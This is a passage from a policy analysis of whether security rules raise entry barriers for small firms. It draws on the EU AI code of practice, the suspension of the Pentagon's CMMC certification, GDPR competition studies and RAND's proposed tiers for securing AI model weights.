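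OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also signed the code, according to CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech*. Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

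These responses suggest that the security measures were not the main obstacle. The smallest of the six companies accepted them, and xAI chose to sign the chapter that contains them. But a developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to prove that it does. A company may therefore have signed because it preferred the code to that alternative, even if the code is expensive to follow.

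### What the cost estimates leave out

There seems to be no published estimate of what the code's security measures cost. The compliance figures that critics of the AI Act often cite do not measure this. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats two of them: compliance could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and could cost as much as €400,000 for some types of system.

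The 17% figure dates from 2021, before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models. It is an estimate of the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements in the Commission's original proposal, for a typical system costing about €170,000. Those requirements include keeping records, checking data and arranging human oversight. The estimate assumed that the company was doing none of this already, so it is closer to an upper limit than an average.

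Neither figure can be applied to model weights, because the cost of guarding weights depends on staff, buildings and hardware, none of which the 2021 estimate was meant to measure. It is a coincidence that 17% of a $100 million training run, or $17 million, is close to the invented $18.6 million price of SL3.

The cost of paperwork is easier to reduce than the cost of security. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published a free template for the safety and security framework that the code requires. A startup could adapt the template instead of paying lawyers to write a framework from scratch, but it would still have to pay for the security measures the framework describes.

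### Does the code strengthen the largest companies?

Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón argue in a study published in August 2026 that the EU has made large technology companies "co-stewards" of the rules meant to govern them. As CircleID summarises the study, regulators depend on these companies' computing infrastructure and technical knowledge, and the companies help work out what assessing risk means in practice. Oleart and Flores Moleón warn that this could help incumbents shape the rules.

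The Commission has not answered the study directly, but its account of the drafting differs from the study's. It says independent experts wrote the code after consulting nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The Commission's AI Office also chairs the task force where signatories discuss how to apply the code. The number of participants doesn't show whose advice counted most, though, and only companies that have built frontier models know from experience what securing them involves.

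The study compares policy documents and doesn't measure whether the code has kept any company out of the market. The removal of SL3 is some evidence against the idea that incumbents designed the code to keep out competitors. The leading laboratories were already close to that level, so meeting it would have been easier for them than for a new frontier developer. They may still have welcomed the removal, since it left them freer to choose their own security.

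The dependence on infrastructure is harder to dismiss. A startup that can't afford its own secure data centre will probably rent from a large cloud provider, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both cloud computing and AI models. Even if renting makes compliance affordable, part of the startup's security spending will go to companies it is trying to compete with.

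## Cybersecurity certification for American defence contractors

The AI laws now in force are too new to show whether security rules drive small firms out of a market. An older American programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), offers more evidence. It requires companies to show that they protect sensitive military information before they can win certain Pentagon contracts. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its plan to have outside assessors check many of these companies, saying the programme was forcing firms out of defence work. Small firms clearly found the programme expensive. But nobody seems to have counted how many left defence work because of it, and most of the expense probably came from security measures that had been compulsory for years.

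### Three levels of protection

CMMC covers information that is sensitive but not classified, such as the production data a small supplier needs to make a weapon part. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, describes three levels:

| Level | What the company handles | Security requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year |
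| 2 | "Controlled unclassified information" | 110 | The company or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that is critical | The same 110 plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment centre, every three years |

The 110 requirements come from NIST SP 800-171, a standard written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. They include staff training, two-factor login and risk monitoring. Much of this is ordinary good practice, so Level 2 is probably closer to RAND's SL2 than to SL3. The extra requirements at Level 3 guard against "advanced persistent threats", the term SB 1047 used for sophisticated, well-resourced attackers.

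The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. But large contractors and some government offices have demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve controlled information. A large contractor can't be sure what it will need to share later, so it asks for the higher certification as a precaution. Because the subcontractor pays most of the cost, the large contractor has little reason to ask for less. Many small firms therefore face a cost that the rule doesn't impose.

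### Why the Pentagon stopped trusting self-assessment

Contractors that handle controlled information have had to meet the NIST standard since 2017, but for eight years the government mostly relied on their own assurances that they complied. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that contractors did not consistently follow the rules. The Pentagon responded by launching CMMC in 2020. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found violations at all of them. The sample was small, and missing a single control could count as a violation, so the review doesn't show how easy the information was to steal. The findings still suggest that the legal requirement had not worked without outside checks.

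A company could underbid honest competitors by skipping security work and keeping quiet about it, whereas admitting to weak security risked losing the contract. Small firms that had paid for good security therefore stood to gain from outside assessment. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes and count verification among the four elements that a regime needs. They found that regimes with a weak element have less compliance and more frequent security gaps.

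After complaints about cost and complexity, the Pentagon simplified the programme and spread it over four phases. Phase I began in November 2025 and let contractors assess themselves. Phase II, due on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor before they could compete. The assessor would read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures. Level 3 reviews would have followed in 2027, and the programme would have applied to every covered contract from November 2028.

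### What certification costs

The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor, and the rest would cover preparation, documents and staff time. The estimate assumed that the company already met all 110 requirements, so it left out the cost of new software, security staff and repairs to a weak network.

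The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) puts the total cost much higher, at up to about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. SBA published these totals without a breakdown or a method. Its independent Office of Advocacy (2026) held an online meeting in March to ask small businesses what certification had cost them, but SBA doesn't say whether it used their answers in its figures. Overwatch Tools, a company that sells compliance packages, points out in *Why "Free" Self-Assessment Costs $388,600* (2026) that both totals are upper limits, so a typical firm might pay far less.

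Public debate often confuses the cost of an assessment with the cost of security. PilieroMazza, a law firm that took part in SBA's discussions, cites the SBA totals and concludes that Phase II would have cost small businesses hundreds of thousands of dollars "in assessment costs". But SBA's two totals differ by only $205,200, which roughly measures what outside assessment adds. Firms that assessed themselves would still pay the other 65% of the higher total. If the Pentagon's $102,000 is a better estimate of the cost of assessment, 83% of SBA's higher total pays for other things. Some of that is paperwork, but most is probably security that the 2017 rules already required.

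Legally, CMMC added only the cost of proving compliance, but a contractor that had ignored the standard would now have to pay for the missing security too. F, the extra cost of a rule in the entry condition, therefore varies between contractors. For a compliant contractor it is the price of the assessment, and for a non-compliant one it is close to the full cost of security and assessment combined.

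A company seeking its first defence contract may also have to pay the full amount before it can compete. CSIS notes that this favours incumbents whose networks already comply. Incumbents may also find it easier to recover the money. A company with a contract that reimburses its costs may be able to charge some of its security spending to the government, while a company on fixed-price contracts must include the expense in future bids. A newcomer has no existing contract through which to recover the money, and may not win one.

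The assessment itself is almost entirely a fixed cost. GAO reports that the Pentagon's estimates for all types of assessment ranged from $4,042 to $117,768. The top of that range is only 15% above the estimate for a small company. An assessment would cost a company that spends $3 million a year 3.4% of its annual budget, and one that spends $3 billion at most 0.004%.

One company with an annual budget of $3 million faced an audit bill close to the Pentagon's prediction, but spent the same amount again to prepare. *Statement of Moshe Schwartz* (Schwartz, 2026), testimony to a House committee, reports that the company spent $100,000 on CMMC in 2025 and was spending another $100,000 on the audit in 2026. Schwartz spoke mainly for the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. If the company had no other compliance costs during the three years that a certificate lasts, the $200,000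 would come to 2.2% of its budget for those years, which is unwelcome but unlikely to put it out of business. SBA's upper limit would come to 6.6%, which could wipe out the profit of many small manufacturers.

Some suppliers say they can meet the requirements for much less. PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage, told the Pentagon that it protects controlled information for more than 3,000 small and medium contractors at under $10,000 a year each. PreVeil has a commercial interest in making this claim, and a manufacturer may also need to protect the machines that use the files. Still, the range from $10,000 a year to nearly $600,000 suggests that the cost depends heavily on how much of a company's network handles the information.

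### The cost of proving security

Universities that do research for the Pentagon made the clearest complaint about the cost of proving compliance. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, told the Pentagon that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. Universities have to maintain security plans, lists of unfixed security problems and overlapping policies, and continuously produce evidence for auditors. EDUCAUSE argued that with less paperwork, universities could spend more on reducing risk.

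EDUCAUSE's claim seems to conflict with CSIS's view that fixing weak security can cost more than an assessment. Both could be right, because EDUCAUSE counts years of record-keeping, while CSIS compares repairs with a single assessment. An institution that already has good security will also spend proportionally more on proving it. EDUCAUSE gave no dollar figures, so its claim is hard to check.

Universities also have trouble applying the standard to the way they work. Their defence research often takes place in open buildings that are also used for teaching and unrelated projects, and it may involve partners in other countries. Some controls are written for organisations that run their own computers, but many universities and small organisations rent theirs from a cloud provider and can't produce the required evidence themselves. EDUCAUSE (2026) adds that people interpret many of the requirements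 so differently that even institutions trying in good faith to comply can fail.

Self-assessment would relieve universities of some of this work, but Cummings warns that it could expose them to lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue a contractor that falsely says it complies. An institution that misread an ambiguous control might have to defend itself in court over a mistake that an outside assessor might have caught. EDUCAUSE therefore asked for legal protection for organisations that follow published guidance and document reasonable care. A small firm without its own lawyers would have even more reason to want that protection.

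The paperwork is useful because a buyer can't see a supplier's security directly. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, August 2026) describes two industry surveys in which contractors had become more confident about their compliance while their ability to prove it lagged. Both surveys came from companies that sell compliance products, but the result fits the inspector general's earlier findings.

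### Too few assessors

Phase II depended on private assessors, and there were far too few of them. According to GAO, 92 organisations were authorised to carry out assessments in December 2025, and there were 633 certified assessors. Each organisation first had to pass a government assessment, and another 14 were still waiting for one. SBA says that Phase II would have made more than 120,000 small businesses seek compliance, or about 1,300 for each authorised organisation. That ratio overstates the shortage, because some of those businesses could have assessed themselves and the requirement would have entered contracts gradually over two years.

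The shortage looks severe even after allowing for this. If a team of three assessors needs two weeks for each company, the 633 assessors could check about 5,300 companies a year, or 16,000 in the three years before the first certificates expired. If only a third of SBA's 120,000 businesses needed an outside assessment, 24,000 would still be waiting. Experts interviewed for *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the Pentagon needed thousands of third-party assessors.

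When assessors are scarce, they can charge more. One contractor told ExecutiveGov that a mock Level 2 assessment cost $40,000, which is more than the Pentagon expected the real assessor to charge. A company that fails the real assessment has to pay for another one.

Waiting for a certificate may do more damage than the fee, because a company can't compete for the contract without one. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Comment Letter CMMC Program Proposed Rule* (2024) reported small businesses' fear that they would be the last to receive certificates if there weren't enough assessors. A large contractor can offer an assessor more work and can afford to book early, while a small one may run out of money before its turn comes. In McAfee and Mialon's terms, the queue could be an antitrust barrier even if every company were eventually certified.

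Pentagon officials told GAO that they could waive the assessment requirement if problems arose. GAO replied that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose of verifying security. It recommended that the Pentagon identify and plan for outside risks, including small firms leaving. The Pentagon agreed in March 2026 and suspended Phase II four months later.

### The suspension

In its 13 July announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War (as the Pentagon now calls itself) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and cited SBA's reports as confirmation that CMMC was forcing innovative companies out. Lopez (2026) reports in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* that Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, called burdensome cybersecurity rules a "barrier to entry". Kirsten Davies, the chief information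 officer, added that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline.

Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, assess themselves and accept occasional government checks. The Department of War's *About CMMC* says a company may pass its Level 2 self-assessment with limited gaps if it closes them within 180 days. McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm, reports the Pentagon will use a list of ten basic security standards as a practical benchmark during the review. According to SBA figures, a small firm that no longer needs an outside assessor could still spend up to $388,600, so the suspension removed at most about a third of the cost.

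The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days to recommend reforms and asked industry for evidence. Its seven questions, listed by the SBA Office of Advocacy, included what companies' five "most prohibitive" costs were and which controls had reduced risk the most. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports Davies as saying that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause and some reform. Companies with complaints had the most reason to write in, so the responses are a poor guide to what contractors in general think. A firm that had already paid for its certificate might well have preferred its competitors to need one too.

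Several responses concerned how to check security, not whether to require it. The Cyber AB, the private body that authorises assessors, defended outside assessment but supported cutting duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations. When assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following the rules, Davies acknowledged that this was unresolved. Davies also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment checks a company at a single moment while threats keep changing. This is a fair criticism of certificates, but it applies at least as strongly to self-assessments, since both last three years.

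In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) argued against loosening the standard. Arrington had been the Pentagon's chief information officer, so two holders of the post disagreed publicly about the programme. Even PilieroMazza, which had pressed for relief, said it had wanted something more limited than a suspension.

By mid-September, when the task force's report was due, the Pentagon had identified its own inconsistent labelling of controlled information as one of the main problems. Better labelling could cut costs without weakening security, because a company that receives less controlled information has fewer computers and employees to protect. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase II was still suspended on 23 November.

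### Did certification drive companies out?

SBA says that the pressures of CMMC caused many firms to "leave or consider leaving" defence work, but it does not say how many left and how many only considered it. *Foundry Industry Comments on Reforming CMMC* warns that companies may choose not to enter the defence market if the cost is out of proportion to the work. GAO describes departures as a possibility. None of these sources measures how many companies left because of CMMC.

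Schwartz cites an earlier GAO finding that the number of small businesses receiving Pentagon contracts fell by 43% between 2011 and 2020, even though the Pentagon's spending with small businesses rose by about 15%. CMMC requirements began entering contracts only in November 2025, so they can't have caused that decline. The NIST standard may have contributed after 2017. But civilian agencies, which CMMC doesn't cover, have also lost many suppliers, and the number of small businesses selling to the federal government as a whole fell by about a third between 2014 and 2023. This suggests a broader cause, such as the difficulty of dealing with the government.

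Surveys support that explanation. In a 2026 poll by Schwartz's association, 56% of companies named paperwork and the purchasing process among the hardest parts of dealing with the government, and 33% named regulation. In the association's 2026 survey, 32% of small businesses reported significant difficulty with delays in getting security clearances or access to classified facilities. Classified work often requires a protected room like those in the SL5 draft, and Schwartz says many small businesses can't afford to build or maintain one. The requirements for classified work are closer to the highest levels of weight security than CMMC is. However, a survey of perceived difficulties doesn't show that any companies left.

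The Pentagon could test its claim with its own contract records. It could compare companies that needed Level 2 with similar companies that needed only Level 1, and see how many in each group stopped bidding after November 2025. If CMMC was driving firms out, the Level 2 group should have shrunk faster. Some departures might be worth accepting because, as CSIS points out, stolen weapons data does the same damage to national security whether it came from a small company or a large one.

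### How far the case applies to AI

In Section 1513 of the defence policy law for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys and build that framework into CMMC, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The framework will apply to contractors that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon. OSIbeyond's *CMMC Is Getting an AI Upgrade* reports that the law's definition of covered technology includes model weights. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, says the framework will address theft and the risk of slowing progress. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) explains that the Pentagon must weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements. The suspension of Phase II leaves Congress's order in place but makes it harder to predict how the Pentagon would check compliance.

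The sums that alarmed defence contractors would hardly matter to a frontier developer. SBA's figure of $593,800 is 0.03% of the budget of the frontier startup in the earlier example and 0.3% of the $200 million startup's. It is 12% of the academic group's $5 million, so a university laboratory that wanted to work on a Pentagon model would have much the same problem as a small manufacturer. But strong weight security costs far more than Level 2, so these percentages understate the burden on frontier developers if the framework demands something like SL4.

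A queue of thousands for assessment is also unlikely, because few companies train frontier models. The government could assess these companies itself, as it planned to do for contractors at Level 3. But judging whether a laboratory can keep out state-backed attackers takes rarer skills than checking the NIST controls, so even a dozen developers might have to compete for the same few experts. Delays would hurt a new developer most if it had to pass the assessment before it could train or sell its model.

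Large AI developers could easily pass security requirements down to their suppliers, as large defence contractors do. Frontier laboratories use outside firms for testing, data and technical work, and the intruders who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview used a contractor's access. A laboratory subject to a strict security law would have good reason to demand the same standard from every supplier, including small firms that never handle model weights. A threshold that exempts small developers would not protect those suppliers.

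A machine shop that dislikes CMMC can give up its Pentagon work and keep its civilian customers, an option that AI developers may lack. An AI company could avoid Section 1513 by not selling to the Pentagon, but a law covering every frontier model would apply in all its markets. At the same compliance cost, such a law would probably cause fewer departures than CMMC, because leaving would mean giving up the whole business. It could do more harm to potential entrants, since they could not start by selling to unregulated customers.

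## What European privacy law did to competition

Economists have measured the effects of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in detail, whereas nobody counted the firms that left defence work because of CMMC. The GDPR controls how organisations collect, use and protect personal data. It took effect on 25 May 2018 and applies to more than 20 million firms, most of them small. Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* and concluded that the compliance costs fell disproportionately on smaller firms. These findings are hard to apply to AI policy because the GDPR did several things at once, and none of the main studies isolates the cost of security.

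### A security duty inside a privacy law

Article 32 of the GDPR requires firms to protect personal data with "appropriate" technical and organisational measures. Like the AI Act, it leaves them to work out what is good enough. Firms must also report data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Many of the costs of complying with the GDPR are fixed, according to *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). A firm has to work out what data it holds, write privacy notices, train its staff and prepare for breaches, even if it holds little data. Some firms must also appoint a data protection officer. Security is partly a variable cost, because cloud providers charge more for better-protected storage and a firm with more data needs more storage.

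Survey estimates of the total cost of compliance range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest. The surveys covered different kinds of firms, so the comparison is rough. But a company that pays about 40 times as much as a small competitor may well have thousands of times the revenue.

### Websites kept their largest suppliers

Websites use outside technology vendors to sell advertising, count visitors and play videos. Many of these vendors receive visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors appeared on 27,303 popular websites. They scanned the sites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France.

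A week after the law took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Most of the cuts came within days of the deadline. Sites mostly dropped smaller vendors, so the market became more concentrated. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration, rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, and by 25% among advertising vendors. The index adds up the squares of all the vendors' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly.

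Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook still lost customers, and gained market share only because their competitors lost more. Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78% of sites to 72%.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and overall concentration had returned almost exactly to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided the risk was small. Vendor use had also been growing before the law, and that growth could have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites to compare with, because even sites outside Europe changed how they treated European visitors.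 The sudden drop in the first week is therefore much better evidence of the law's effect than the recovery is.

Later studies of other online markets disagree about how long the effects lasted:

- **Website traffic:** *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that less popular sites suffered more, and that traffic was still more concentrated 18 months after the law took effect. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) also found small sites vulnerable, but the harm did not shrink steadily as sites got larger.
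- **Tracking:** *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) describes the overall structure of the industry as largely unaffected, though the law may have increased concentration.
- **Social media:** Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR reduced concentration up to 2020 and had very little effect afterwards.

### Half as many new apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47%.

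The apps that disappeared had only about 3% of the market. The new apps that were never released probably mattered more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall.

The study's weakness is its comparison group. In the year after the law took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of those from six distant countries, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but the numbers would also fit a cause unrelated to Europe.

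Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) proposed that Google's own removal of outdated apps could explain many of the disappearances from its store. Google announced the removals in December 2017 and carried out the store's first big clean-up in 2018. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps after the GDPR took effect, roughly as many as before. The GDPR therefore probably caused much less than a third of Google's apps to disappear.

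Google's clean-up is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because their number also halved in Apple's store. However, the fall began in 2017, before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for it, or something else may have discouraged them.

A 2019 survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so it may understate the effect.

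Even if the GDPR caused the whole fall in new apps, compliance costs were only part of the reason. Apps earned about two-thirds of their revenue from advertising, and the law restricted the use of personal data to target it. If Δ is the revenue a developer loses this way, the entry condition becomes:

E[π] − Δ ≥ K + F

Suppose an app would earn $12,000 and cost $10,000 to make. The developer would still launch it if the law only added $1,000 in compliance costs or only reduced advertising revenue by $1,500. If the law did both, the app would earn $10,500 and cost $11,000, so the developer would not launch it. A rule requiring AI developers to secure their model weights would raise compliance costs but usually cause little or no loss of revenue, unless strict limits on outgoing data reduced what a developer could sell.

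### The cost of data for small and large firms

Demirer and colleagues had a better comparison group. They used records from a large cloud provider to follow about 37,000 firms between 2015 and 2021, and compared European firms with American firms in the same industry that had used similar amounts of cloud computing. They left out multinationals, which the GDPR might cover only in part. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American ones.

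The researchers then estimated how much more expensive data must have become to explain those choices. The increase averaged 22% and fell steadily with firm size, from 29% for the smallest fifth of firms to 14% for the largest fifth. These estimates are inferred from firms' behaviour and depend on assumptions, such as that European and American firms would otherwise have followed the same technological trends.

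These figures include only variable costs. A data protection officer's salary doesn't depend on how much data the firm stores, so this method doesn't capture it. The full burden was probably even more unequal.

The law raised production costs only slightly for most firms, because data accounts for little of what they spend. Demirer and colleagues estimate that variable production costs rose by about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. If higher data costs affect small and large software firms' total costs in the same way, the smallest firms' costs rose by only about a third of a percentage point more than the largest firms' did. That puts small firms at a disadvantage, but it is unlikely to put many of them out of business. The fixed costs of compliance, which the study doesn't measure, might do so.

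*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a separate estimate that the GDPR reduced technology firms' profits by 2.1%. It calls the heavier burden on small firms the most robust finding and argues for reserving the strictest duties for the largest companies. France's data protection regulator, CNIL (2025), warns against applying results from advertising technology to the rest of the economy, because that industry is unusually dependent on personal data. Companies with a stake in the rules funded some of the research. Amazon, for example, paid for a study that attributed lower profits at small firms and less venture investment to the GDPR, according to MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025).

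### Why large firms did better

The direct cost of compliance is the simplest explanation. Carl Frey, who co-wrote the study of profits, told Tech Monitor that the largest technology companies already had the money and skills to comply. But small firms could buy some of what they lacked, and the law created opportunities for new firms to sell it. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) describes the growth of companies that sell websites the pop-ups that ask visitors for consent. Fewer than 20 existed before the GDPR. One of them, Iubenda, served more than 40% of the websites that used such a service, but new competitors such as Cookiebot and OneTrust soon took much of its market.

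A small supplier with no compliance costs can still be hurt if its customers move to large suppliers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large vendors because their products are better, or because they seem less likely to cause legal trouble. Visitors' choices don't seem to have mattered much, since concentration rose by 25 points both on sites with a consent tool and on those without one.

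The study can't fully separate product quality from legal caution. Websites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. This may be because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so even a few European visitors would bring a large risk for little reward. On the other hand, Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's shared system for recording consent in 2018, so keeping them meant extra compliance work. Most websites kept them anyway, which suggests that the websites valued their products.

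Limits on data use probably mattered too. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that were likely to handle personal data and by 6% among the others. If websites had only become wary of small companies, the two increases should have been closer.

| What changed | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | Down 15% after a week | None by the end of 2018 |
| Concentration among all vendors | Up 17% after a week | Up 0.6% by the end of 2018 |
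| Concentration among advertising vendors | Up 25% after a week | Up 6% by the end of 2018 |
| Concentration of website traffic | Strongest after 3 to 9 months | Still present after 18 months |
| New apps in Google's store | Down 47% by late 2019 | Still low in 2020, at about 60,000 a quarter compared with 200,000 before |

The longest-lasting effects mostly involve businesses that depend on advertising, which the GDPR's limits on data use hurt most. The GDPR is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a rule that covers only security.

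### How far this applies to weight security

The GDPR covers almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data. Regulators have fined restaurants as well as Meta, and a quarter of the published fines were under €2,000. One of the GDPR's few exemptions spares some firms with fewer than 250 employees from keeping detailed records. Laws on frontier AI cover a handful of developers, so they can't raise costs for thousands of small firms in the same way.

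Weight security could be a much heavier burden than the GDPR for a small developer covered by the law. In the invented example, SL3 costs 9% of the startup's $200 million budget. That is about 15 times the 0.6% rise in software firms' variable costs under the GDPR, though the GDPR figure leaves out fixed costs. But a strict weight security rule would cover very few firms, far fewer than the GDPR.

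The GDPR may also have achieved some of its security aims. Accounting Today's *Study finds GDPR reduced value but increased cybersecurity* reports that companies subject to the law lost market value in the week it became enforceable but had fewer data breaches in the long term. If weight security rules were similarly effective, fewer thefts would offset part of their cost to developers.

### Could customers still avoid exempt developers?

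An exemption would not have saved the small vendors that websites dropped, because the websites were trying to reduce their own legal risk. Small AI developers could face the same problem. If the law made large developers prove that they protect their weights, customers might see a company without that proof as unsafe, even if the law exempted that company.

Customers have less reason to do this with AI. A website could be fined for sharing personal data with the wrong vendor, but a company that uses an AI model isn't normally responsible if someone steals the developer's weights. The company cares more about its own data, which a developer can protect well even if it guards its weights badly. But if the developer trained the model on a customer's confidential documents, stolen weights might reveal some of their contents.

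Large buyers may still ask for a certificate because it is an easy test to apply. Large defence contractors have demanded CMMC certificates from subcontractors that didn't need them, and a bank or government department could treat AI developers the same way. Many companies also use several AI models, so they could drop the smallest supplier with little disruption, much as websites dropped their extra advertising vendors.

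An exempt developer can at least choose how to respond. Let L be the profit it would lose by refusing to get certified. It will pay for certification only if that costs less than L, so its entry condition is:

E[π] ≥ K + min(F, L)

Suppose customers who bring a startup $10 million a year in profit ask it to meet SL3, and the fixed part of SL3 costs $14.6 million a year, as in the earlier example. The startup would do better to lose those customers, which would cost it $10 million a year. A law that covered the startup would have cost it at least $14.6 million a year, so the exemption still helps, but less than it appears to.

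A frontier startup hoping to sell mainly to banks and governments would have more to lose and would probably pay for the certificate. A cheap certificate for a lower level of security could even help a small developer win customers. Developers that publish their weights would mostly avoid the problem.

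## Federal proposals and the charge that large developers write their own rules

The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to secure their model weights. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, and critics accused large developers of trying to turn their own practices into a barrier for rivals. How much such rules would hurt new entrants depends on the level of security required, and the companies' proposals mostly leave that level for others to set.

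### RAND's three tiers

Mitch and colleagues warned in their RAND report that strict standards could favour well-resourced companies, but they also outlined a law that would impose such standards. Congress would give an agency in the Commerce Department the power to inspect developers, and a five-member board would set the boundaries between three tiers. The cost column below assumes, as before, that 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million.

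| Tier | Training compute (operations) | Rough cost of computing | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $100 million | Baseline controls, defences against state-backed attackers, regular audits, simulated attacks by the government |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | $100,000 to $100 million | Baseline controls, a security plan, a yearly audit |
| 3 | Below 10²³ | Under $100,000 | Baseline controls, registration of models, a statement of compliance |

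The middle tier is very wide. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ operations and would belong in it. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment in the training data. A model with 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good laptop, would therefore need about 7 × 10²³ operations to learn from 15 trillion fragments. Most startups that train general-purpose language models from scratch would probably fall into this tier, as would some university laboratories. The academic group in the earlier example, which spends $2 million a year on computing, would reach the middle tier by spending 5% of that on one model. The lowest tier would be left with small research models and student projects.

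The lower tiers would still be expensive. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the baseline controls could roughly match SL3. In the earlier example, SL3 cost three times the academic group's entire budget when fixed costs were large. A law like this could end most training of language models at universities, even though few thieves would want to steal those models.

Mitch and colleagues probably did not intend that. They describe the law as covering "select AI labs" with high-risk models, offer the thresholds only as examples, and want requirements to match each developer's risk and capacity. But the sketch shows how a tiered law can exclude small developers that can't afford the controls, even if their audits are lighter.

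The fines would be easier on small companies. A developer would first get a deadline to fix its security, such as 90 days for a moderate problem. If it missed the deadline, the agency could fine it $100,000 or more for gaps in its paperwork. For a systemic failure, the fine might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day. Total fines could not exceed a fixed share of yearly revenue. If that share were 2%, a laboratory with $10 billion in revenue would reach its limit of $200 million after 38 days. A company with $50 million in revenue would owe at most $1 million, and a startup with no revenue would owe nothing. The agency could still order the startup to stop training or selling its models, which might put it out of business if it had only one.

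### Voluntary alternatives

Mitch and colleagues compare this regime with three that developers could choose not to join:

| Approach | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | High | High |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Low | None |

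These ratings are the researchers' judgments about the industry as a whole, so they don't show how the burden would differ between large and small developers.

Under the federal authorisation, the required security would depend on the data that agencies use with a model. Personnel records would require SL3 or less, law enforcement data SL4, and secret intelligence SL5. A startup could begin with work that requires the least security, or avoid federal customers altogether. Even incumbents might have to spend more, because several of them already supply agencies through approved cloud services and so avoid applying the full set of federal controls to the systems where they develop their models.

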